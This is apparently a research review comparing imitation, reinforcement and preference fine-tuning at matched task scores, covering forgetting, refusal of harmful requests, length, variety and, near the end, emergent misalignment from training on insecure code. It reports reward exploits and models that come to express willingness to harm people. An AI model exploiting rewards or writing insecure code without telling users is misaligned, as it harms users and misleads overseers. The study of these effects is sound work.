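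| Run | Final reward | Final side effects | Side effects at a reward of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with exploit | 1.2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| A, without exploit | 0.8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B, with exploit | 1.6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| B, without exploit | 1.2 | 2 | 1.3 |

Averaged over all the finished runs, methods A and B have the same side effects. Comparing only the two finished runs with a reward of 1.2 makes B look three times as safe as A, with side effects of 2 against 6. Of those two runs, only A's found the exploit.

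Reading the full curves avoids much of this bias, because every run passes through a reward of 0.8. At that reward, the average side effects are 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B. B still has an advantage, but it is much smaller than it appears from the finished runs. The problem returns at a reward of 1.2, because the A run without the exploit never reaches it. The comparison should therefore stay within the range of rewards that every run covers. If a higher target is unavoidable, researchers should report how many runs of each method failed to reach it.

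Another reply is that a developer can follow the rule "train with this method until the held-out reward reaches 0.8, then stop." An experimenter could assign that rule to some runs and the equivalent rule for another method to others, then compare all the results without selecting among them. This comparison would help a developer choose a method for reaching that reward. It wouldn't show what each method would do on a fixed training schedule, where some of the side effects may come from a higher reward.

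The side-effect measure can introduce the same kind of selection. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on exact matches scored highest on multi-step questions among completed attempts with two searches, at 0.386 compared with 0.378 and 0.341 for the other two models. But it failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the others, and the unfinished attempts were probably not a random sample of the questions. de la Fuente and Conmy had a similar problem with a trained model that finished only 71% of its answers on a science test, so they checked how the original model did on the questions the trained model had finished.

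Yao and colleagues' *newly rewarded failure rate* also selects on reward. It is the proportion of hacking among responses that score higher than the SFT model's response to the same prompt. They take a rate above the overall hacking rate as evidence that RL actively creates failures. But suppose a model refuses a harmless question 20% of the time, and the reward is higher for refusing than for answering. If we treat two of this model's responses as "before" and "after", the second scores higher only when it is a refusal and the first is not. The newly rewarded failure rate is therefore 100% without any training. Their stronger evidence is that, in some runs, the judge rated the trained model's responses lower than the SFT model's while the proxy reward went up. Applying the measure to two samples from the SFT model would show how much of the difference in rates arises without RL.

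### Several side effects at once

Most comparisons involve more than one side effect, and it is tempting to combine them into a single score. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets of a large dataset, using different rules to select the examples. They measured changes in eight behaviours: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, length, truthfulness, agreement with false claims, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and calibration. Their drift score is

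$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{8} \left(\frac{w_j\, \Delta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in behaviour $j$ from a model trained on randomly selected examples, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that behaviour across seeds under random selection, and $w_j$ is an optional weight. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ puts percentages and word counts on a common scale, so that a behaviour that varies a lot from seed to seed doesn't dominate the total.

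The table compares random selection with two other rules: choosing examples that the model predicted poorly (high loss), and choosing examples that a separate scorer rated highly.

| Selection rule | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 0.36 |

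The last two models score within 0.8 points of each other on the task, so this is close to a task-matched comparison. Their drift scores are also similar, but the high-loss model became more willing to help with harmful requests, while the high-quality model became less willing. Because the formula squares each change, an improvement raises the drift score as much as an equally large deterioration. Zeng and colleagues therefore always report the eight signed changes beside the total.

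The size of the score is also hard to interpret. If all the weights were 1, a score of 0.42 would mean that no behaviour had moved by more than 0.42 of its standard deviation between seeds. The 4.3-point change in refusing harmful requests would then be well within the noise. So either the weights were much smaller than 1 or the drift was less impressive than it sounds. Estimating $\sigma_j$ from three seeds adds uncertainty, since the estimate can easily be a sixth of the true value or nearly twice it.

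Even a method with no real drift gets a positive score, because random differences don't cancel once they are squared. With weights of 1, known standard deviations and three independent seeds per method, the average score from noise alone would be about 2.2. An experimenter can find the baseline for their setup by calculating the score between two groups of runs that used the same method.

A simple average has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a change that affects only a few behaviours. In a preliminary test, Kaplan found no change in the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour, although self-interested answers had become much more common. He then wrote new questions to confirm that increase, and the estimate shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is expected when a behaviour is chosen because its measured effect was among the largest.

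Separate plots of each side effect against reward avoid these problems, but eight plots give more chances of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the measurements are independent, at least one of eight tests will be significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. Zeng and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the proportion of false discoveries. It sorts the eight p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/8$. The first $k$ p-values then count as significant. A p-value of 0.02 would not pass if the other seven were large, because the threshold for the smallest is 0.00625.

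## Do imitation and reinforcement learning preserve old skills and safety equally?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at tasks it used to do well (*catastrophic forgetting*) and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Several groups report that SFT, which teaches by imitation, causes more of both problems than RL does. A fair test is task-matched, meaning it compares the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task rather than at equal learned proxy reward, but not all of the studies did this.

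### Dozens of runs per method

Shenfeld and colleagues trained an open Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. Their RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Their SFT runs imitated worked answers, which came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. They kept only answers that reached the correct result. They measured the model's old skills with six benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

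They plotted each trained model's accuracy on the new task against its average accuracy on the old ones. A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other model from the same method does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. For each method, they fitted a curve to the models within 2 points of the frontier. The gap between the two curves at a given new-task accuracy therefore compares SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL, which gave SFT more chances to find a good compromise.

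RL still preserved old skills better than SFT on all three tasks. With RL, the model's old skills stayed almost constant as its accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT on mathematics, even small gains in accuracy came with a sharp loss of old skills. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT model kept some old skills at modest accuracy, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT. So did a 7-billion-parameter robot controller that learned to pick up a can in simulation and was then tested on opening and closing drawers, which it could already do.

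A benchmark score can also fall for a superficial reason, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models with similar new-task accuracy represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 means the representations have the same structure as the original model's, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. Formatting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

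### One picture, five right answers

Running RL on language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A neural network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task and an unrelated one, recognizing items of clothing, from 500 images of each kind. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

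RL rewarded any correct label, while SFT trained the model to imitate particular correct labels that the experimenters had chosen arbitrarily. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

Suppose that before this training, when shown a picture of a 4, the network gives each even label 18% of the time and each odd label 2% of the time. The table compares three policies that are always right. The KL divergence takes the new policy as its first argument.

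| New policy for a picture of a 4 | Accuracy | KL from the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Each even label 20% of the time | 100% | 0.11 nats |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 100% | 1.02 nats |
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.71 nats |

The top row shows the least-KL policy, which removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative frequencies of the right ones. The policies in the other two rows also unlearn correct answers, which does not improve accuracy.

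In about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints, forgetting followed the same curve in KL regardless of how the network was trained. A quadratic in KL(original ‖ trained) explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. This KL was averaged over pictures of digits, so calculating it required no data from the old task. With the order of the networks reversed, the quadratic explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. In the language models, a quadratic in KL explained 71%.

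If forgetting depends more on KL than on the algorithm, SFT should forget little when its labels require little change. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating the least-KL distribution for every image and drawing the SFT labels from it. Training on these *oracle* labels preserved more of the old task than RL did. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and the new model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. SFT can therefore preserve old skills with the right demonstrations. The tests don't isolate KL as the cause, though, since oracle labels probably require smaller changes of every kind.

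The oracle is defined using the KL divergence with the original network as the first argument. This divergence is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong label, because the original network sometimes does. The distribution in the top row therefore minimizes only the terms for the correct labels.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple linear classifier. Correct demonstrations also reflect arbitrary stylistic preferences, and fitting those preferences can shift the boundary between meanings and disrupt earlier predictions. In this model, RL avoids the problem when equally correct answers start out equally likely, because exact gradient updates keep them equally likely.

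### Why RL tends to stay nearby

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the result. It trains on the model's own current outputs, known as *on-policy* data, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a direct preference method that used stored examples of both right and wrong answers, behaved much like SFT. On-policy data therefore seems to explain the result.

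Their explanation starts with a model that samples answers and keeps the correct ones. The kept answers have the same relative frequencies as before, so of all the distributions that are always right, theirs is the closest in KL to the model's current one. The model is trained towards that distribution, then sampled again, and the process repeats. SFT instead moves the model towards whatever distribution produced the demonstrations, which may be far from the model's own.

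They prove that this process converges to the least-KL policy among the perfectly accurate ones the model can represent. The proof assumes that the model fits the kept answers almost perfectly in each round, and that the set of representable policies has a geometric property that they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

Ordinary gradient steps can depart from this ideal even in a simple case. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. Each answer has an adjustable logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. Gradient ascent on expected reward raises the logits of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's lead over B grows. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, A is roughly 30 times as likely as B, up from 4 times at the start. The KL is then about 0.76 nats, while the minimum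 for that accuracy is 0.64. A policy that reached the same accuracy by giving only B would have a KL of 2.2 nats. RL therefore moves the policy somewhat further from the original than necessary here, but keeps it much closer than imitation of the rarer answer would.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats old and new behaviour as two separate clusters of responses. At its optimum, SFT on new examples alone puts no probability on the old cluster, while mixing in a fraction $\lambda$ of old examples keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the probability there. RL disturbs the old cluster by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the distance between the clusters grows. However, the RL target in this analysis includes the old behaviour from the start, so the theorem partly assumes RL's advantage.

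*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) simulated old and new behaviour as bell curves and found that RL also begins to forget the old behaviour when the new behaviour is far from anything the policy currently does.

### Does KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In SFT, the models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and RL used GRPO. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the larger models. A drop is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests.

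| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | RL: gain | RL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Each run made two passes through the data, so the gains are not matched. This mismatch hardly matters in the three rows where RL gained more and still forgot less. For Qwen on MMLU, the two gains are only a point apart, but SFT's drop was 14.4 points larger. On instruction following, SFT gained about 7 points more, so part of its larger drop might come from having learned more.

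One of their experiments did aim for equal accuracy. They let the model generate new answers at the start of each pass, ran SFT on the correct ones, and continued until accuracy matched that of ordinary SFT. This caused little or no forgetting, so the data may only need to be approximately on-policy.

Their evidence on KL is more mixed. For the two smallest models, RL had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop on every task, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and the drop was only 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains 27% of the variance in the drop. The model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons between SFT that imitated the larger model and SFT that imitated the initial model's own correct answers.

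KL values were also hard to compare across tasks. RL on Countdown moved the smaller Qwen model 35 nats from its starting point with a drop of 0.9 points, while SFT on the model's own MMLU answers moved it 3 nats with a drop of 14 points. Response length may explain some of this, because longer answers can accumulate more KL. Chen and colleagues also estimated KL from only 100 examples, which would weaken any correlation.

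The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points after SFT on the initial model's own correct answers to MMLU questions, and its KL was almost ten times RL's. In theory, this kind of SFT should cause very little forgetting, because those answers are samples from the least-KL distribution, the language-model counterpart of the oracle labels in ParityMNIST. Training must have moved the model well past that distribution. One likely cause is that the model learned the particular wording of the answers, since only five were sampled per question.

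Even a strong correlation would not guarantee that old skills are preserved, because Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on prompts from the new task. If the new task is chemistry, a model could answer chemistry questions exactly as before and still have lost its ability to write code. *TMS* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in average score on old tasks, but the bound requires KL measured on old-task prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that a penalty on new-task prompts protects old tasks only if the two sets of prompts are close enough.

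KL on old prompts doesn't fully predict forgetting either. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured this KL after training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their RL model had a larger KL than their SFT model but retained more of its old skills. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only limits how much forgetting a given KL allows.

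They looked for the explanation in the model's *circuits*, the sets of internal components that produce its answers. They identified 297 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, as the original model's circuit for chemistry questions. About 68% of these heads were still in the RL model's circuit, compared with 52% for SFT. But this circuit is for chemistry questions, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about old skills such as coding.

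The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude about RL. The RL run started from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. It also grouped models into broad bands of new-task accuracy, such as 50–65%, instead of matching accuracy exactly. SFT learned the task faster. All the results come from one model.

### Was SFT tuned for the right thing?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) challenged the idea that SFT forgets because its data are off-policy, arguing that much of the reported forgetting came from aggressive training settings. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned tool use, the settings with the highest new-task accuracy caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered that accuracy by 1.03 points, or one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more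 of the old skills.

They also revisited the worst case from Chen and colleagues, the Llama model trained on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the task, and the model lost essentially none of its old skills. This removed a gap of nearly 39 points without using on-policy data.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one of their tests. The model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain the disagreement. With 12,000 training examples, batches of 128 give 94 updates per pass and batches of 16 give 750, so small batches give a model with a low learning rate more chances to learn.

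It is less clear how far the challenge applies to Shenfeld and colleagues' original result. Their frontier already uses the SFT runs that retained the most, so choosing settings by new-task accuracy alone can't explain the result. The range of settings they tried could explain it, because a frontier includes only the models they trained. Their lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 0.00001 and their smallest batch size was 16.

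Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with SDFT, an on-policy imitation method developed by Shenfeld and others. In SDFT, a copy of the model has the demonstration in its prompt, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions on outputs the model itself generates. SDFT retained old skills under a wider range of settings, but SFT was highly competitive once they chose settings for both gain and retention. On-policy training may therefore be the safer choice for a developer who can't do much tuning, even if carefully tuned SFT can do as well.

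They propose two ways to choose settings. One adds the change in new-task accuracy to the average change in old-task accuracy and picks the highest total. The other sets a limit on forgetting and maximizes the gain within it. Either would reject a setting that loses 9 points on old skills to gain 1 point on new ones, though the sum gives a point of refusal the same weight as a point of trivia.

A KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original outputs, doesn't always preserve old skills. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents, which have no answer key to base a reward on. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models lost about as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and coding with the penalty as without it. The researchers also found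 that the more a model had improved on a task during post-training, the more it tended to lose later, with a correlation of about 0.9. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so that behaviour may be similarly fragile.

### Refusals after training on mathematics

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used five sets of harmful prompts to compare models before and after fine-tuning, mostly on mathematics. One automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another gave a yes-or-no verdict. RL with verifiable rewards lowered the average score by 0.019, while SFT raised it by 0.828. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points under RL and rose by 24.8 under SFT.

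The comparison did not match the models on task performance. Both SFT models were public models that other teams had trained on reasoning examples. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as one of the RL runs, so these three models and their shared base model are the most comparable. The table gives their accuracy on two mathematics tests, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME competition, and their share of harmful answers on the largest prompt set.

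| Model | MATH500 | AIME | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| After RL | 82.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
| s1.1 (SFT) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 50.3% |

RL barely changed this model's math accuracy, while SFT raised it a lot, so these results don't show how harmful an RL model would be at 60% on AIME, or an SFT model at 17%. The two SFT models also differ greatly in harmfulness at similar accuracy, so the choice of training data seems to matter a lot.

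The RL model's rate of harmful answers also rose, by 5.8 points, almost four times the standard error. On the four smaller prompt sets, its rate changed by no more than 2.5 points. The increase doesn't show in the average across all RL runs because that average includes a specialist mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 63% of the same prompts before RL. That model's rate fell to 53% with one RL algorithm and 38% with another.

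Some smaller models gained a lot from RL without becoming much more harmful. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, while its harmful answers on the largest set rose from 26.1% to 28.2%. But it started as a pretrained model without instruction tuning, so it had less safety training to lose.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little drift. They treat each answer as following one of several paths, where path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of success and $s(r)$ of being safe. Ideal KL-penalized RL multiplies the probability of each path by a factor proportional to $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, which changes average safety by

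$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both quantities calculated under the reference policy. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Independence is a strong condition. Suppose a model uses a cautious style half the time and a compliant style the other half. The cautious style is safe 90% of the time and succeeds 40% of the time, while the compliant style is safe 50% and succeeds 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy uses the compliant style 88% of the time, and average safety falls from 70% to 55%.

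The formula also applies to each prompt separately. No answer to a request for help with a crime earns any mathematics reward, so the ideal policy would answer that request exactly as before. But a real network uses the same weights for mathematics and refusals, so training on one can change the other, an effect the theory does not include.

### Fifteen kinds of behaviour

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and acceptance of correction. The average result moved by 4.96 percentage points under SFT and by 1.53 under RL. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted clearly under SFT and 3 under RL.

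These averages, like Zeng and colleagues' drift score, count improvements as much as deteriorations, and about half the SFT changes were improvements. Noise also inflates the averages, so it may account for some of RL's 1.53 points.

The methods used the same amount of training data but ended at different task accuracies. SFT's learning rate was two to four times RL's, which could explain some of SFT's drift if Joshi and colleagues are right. Only RL had a KL penalty in the main comparison, and each combination of model, method and task was run only once.

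A separate test added a KL penalty to SFT. Average drift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one, in contrast to Padmanabhan and colleagues' results with documents. The penalty moved behaviour back towards the original model whether SFT had improved or worsened it. A strong penalty can also slow learning, so a fair test would compare drift with and without the penalty once both models reach the same accuracy.

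Elcock and colleagues also tested checkpoints during training. One Qwen model had lost 7.4 points in instruction following by the first checkpoint of SFT on mathematics, and 11.8 points by the end. They doubt that stopping early would prevent most of the drift, because much of it can appear by the time the model has learned the task. RL models stayed near their starting behaviour for most of training. Plotting drift against task accuracy for both sets of checkpoints would show how much of the difference between the methods remains at equal accuracy.

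## What happens to length, variety and misconduct at equal scores?

Even when training preserves a model's skills and refusals, it can change how much the model writes, how often it repeats itself, and whether it cheats when a task allows it. Length is the easiest of these to measure. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n has a near-optimal win rate for its KL divergence, and they also compared how much different methods lengthen responses at similar win rates.

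### Twice the words for the same win rate

The experiments started from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on human-preferred dialogue or summaries. The same openly available reward model labelled the training pairs and determined which responses won in the test, so no method had an advantage over another from training on the test's own judgements. The experiments compared best-of-8 with DPO and IPO, each trained with several values of $\beta$.

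Best-of-8 reached a high win rate with little change in average length. The DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length. Length varied widely in ways that estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

The likely cause is that IPO's loss controls only the *gap* between two responses. If a response outranks a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses, best-of-n multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. For the best and worst of $n$ samples, the logarithms of these factors differ on average by

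$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u_{\text{best}} - \log u_{\text{worst}}] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is 18.15 for eight samples. True best-of-8 produces this gap by raising the log-probability of the best sample by 1.2 on average and lowering that of the worst by 16.9. But lowering the best by 5 and the worst by 23.15 gives the same gap. The best response is then about 150 times rarer than before, and its lost probability has to go to responses outside the training pairs. In the experiments, it tended to go to very long ones.

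Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains a model to imitate best-of-8 sampling, so it needs to generate only one sample per answer. Its loss includes an SFT term that keeps the best responses likely. BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than DPO or IPO for the same change in length, even when those methods trained on the same best and worst samples.

Doubling the length of answers isn't always a fault. Gui and colleagues kept only dialogue with responses under 500 characters, so the reference model gave short answers, and some questions need longer ones. But if the reward model scores answers higher just for being long, part of the win rate of a model that doubles its length comes from length alone. Its answers could then be worse in other ways than those of a model that has the same win rate but writes shorter answers.

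Length also doesn't measure changes in what a response says. When asked whether the world is flat or round, the BoNBoN model called it flat "to a great extent" before describing the evidence for a sphere. That answer looks like a success on a length plot, and so can a refusal that is as long as the answer it replaces.

### Does preference training reduce variety?

An early and influential study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared SFT with RL on 7-billion-parameter models that summarized Reddit posts or followed instructions. It sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. RL substantially reduced variety among responses to the same prompt. It also reduced variety across prompts, though by less and only on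 some measures, which suggests that the model had adopted a particular style regardless of the prompt.

However, the RL models also gave better responses, so the comparison was not at equal quality. A model that fails in many different ways can score well on variety, and random text would score even better. Some of the variety that RL removed may have been bad answers.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among outputs that met a quality threshold. They wrote 108 prompts that describe the input to a program but leave its purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program passes if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on every test, even if their code differs.

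An invented example shows how the quality bar can change the conclusion.

| Method | Working programs out of 32 | Different working programs | As a share of working programs | As a share of all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12 | 10 | 83% | 31% |
| RL | 28 | 18 | 64% | 56% |

The RL model's successful samples repeat each other more, but it succeeds so much more often that a user who draws 32 samples gets more usable ideas from it.

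Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in families of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On programs, models trained with RL scored 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models on a measure of variety that accounts for quality, and 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations lower on three measures that ignore quality. DPO's advantage over SFT was clear on short stories but small and not statistically significant on programs. Among working programs, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models, and RL increased duplication most.

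The evidence for RL's advantage on programs comes from only three RL models, each tested with three prompt templates. Those models had been trained with SFT and DPO first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The quality threshold is also low, since a program that only returns the length of its input would pass.

The scoring can also reward higher quality even when variety has fallen. For stories, each pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the dissimilarity between the stories. If both ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while dissimilarity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.26. For programs, the pairwise score counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set of sixteen identical working programs and sixteen broken ones would score 52%, although it contains only one usable idea.

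A developer who has a fixed number of samples and no way to check them benefits from RL's higher success rate. But if failures are easy to discard, as when a team automatically tests the programs it generates, drawing more samples from the SFT model may give more variety.

### Variety at similar win rates

A quality bar removes bad outputs, but it doesn't make two models equally good. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They compared SFT, PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one loss. Some of the resulting models happen to be close in quality.

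When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained only on Reddit data, its semantic diversity was 0.46 with SFT, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO, where 0 means that all the summaries of an article have the same meaning. DPO's win rate on Reddit posts was 30 points higher than SFT's, so those two versions differ in quality as well as diversity. But ORPO's lower diversity is hard to explain by better summaries, because its win rates were almost the same as SFT's, at 61.0% against 59.6% on Reddit posts and 35.3% against 36.1% on news.

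The next experiment used *pseudo-labels* for news. A larger teacher model summarized each article, and its summary was labeled as better than the original in the training data. The table gives the results for four methods.

| Method | Win rate on news | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |
| KTO | 83.0% | 0.07–0.08 |
| ORPO | 82.4% | 0.07–0.08 |
| GRPO | 80.2% | 0.25 |

The win rates are within 5 points of each other, yet GRPO kept about three times as much variety. It had a higher win rate and more variety than DPO. PPO scored 0.22 for variety, which is also higher than the three direct methods. Kirk and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that RL always reduces variety the most.

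The difference probably comes from how each method uses the teacher's summaries. DPO, KTO and ORPO make the teacher's wording more likely. GRPO scores the model's own summaries with a reward model trained on the pairs, so the teacher's wording affects the model only through those scores. Karouzos and colleagues also cite the KL penalty as a cause.

About 10% of summaries from the models trained on pseudo-labels opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends. The teacher used this frame at a similar rate, 10.5%, but it appeared in only 0.2% of human summaries. This repetition did not lower the win rate because the judge reads one summary at a time, and each was fluent and sensible. A reward model also scores responses one at a time, so it can't measure variety across a set. Two methods matched on reward may therefore still differ in variety.

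### The most varied policy at a given reward

The policy closest to the reference at a given reward is not usually the most varied one. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive both policies from the same constraint on average reward. Minimizing KL divergence gives the tilted policy. Maximizing *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, gives

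$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

The reference policy has dropped out of the formula, so responses with equal rewards become equally likely.

In the earlier example, a prompt has four responses. A and B have a reward of 1, C and D have a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. All three policies below have an average reward of 0.9.

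| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Mostly B | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| Most varied | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

The most varied policy has an excess KL of 0.20 nats, which a developer might accept for a brainstorming tool. The "mostly B" policy has an even larger excess but no more variety than the tilted policy. A developer therefore can't tell from excess KL whether a method has added variety or only replaced one most common answer with another.

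With real text, the reference policy makes gibberish unlikely, even where the reward model fails to score it low. The formula leaves out this effect. Pan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their RL experiments on mathematics. Encouraging entropy on wrong answers caused reward to fall sharply, so they applied the entropy term only to correct answers.

They also trained on stored preference pairs, which gave some close matches in quality. When training started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their entropy method scored 7.92 out of 10 for quality and 38.7 for variety, compared with 7.90 and 37.0 for the standard objective. The quality gap is well within run-to-run noise, while the variety gap is many times larger than that noise. Some of the variety lost in preference training therefore comes from the chosen objective and isn't needed to reach the higher score.

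### When misconduct grows after the task score stops

*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and its answers on subjects other than code then expressed a willingness to harm people.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and matching versions on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another model rated the completions. To separate the effect of the insecure code from the general effect of fine-tuning, they counted a run as misaligned if its ratings were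 significantly worse than those of the secure-code version.

Seven runs became misaligned. For each one, the table gives the last checkpoint before the difference became significant, and how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned by then. Training lasted 40 steps.

| Model | Last safe step | Task skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% |
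| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task skill. The second DeepSeek run had learned the whole task by step 8, and the misalignment appeared during the remaining 32 steps.

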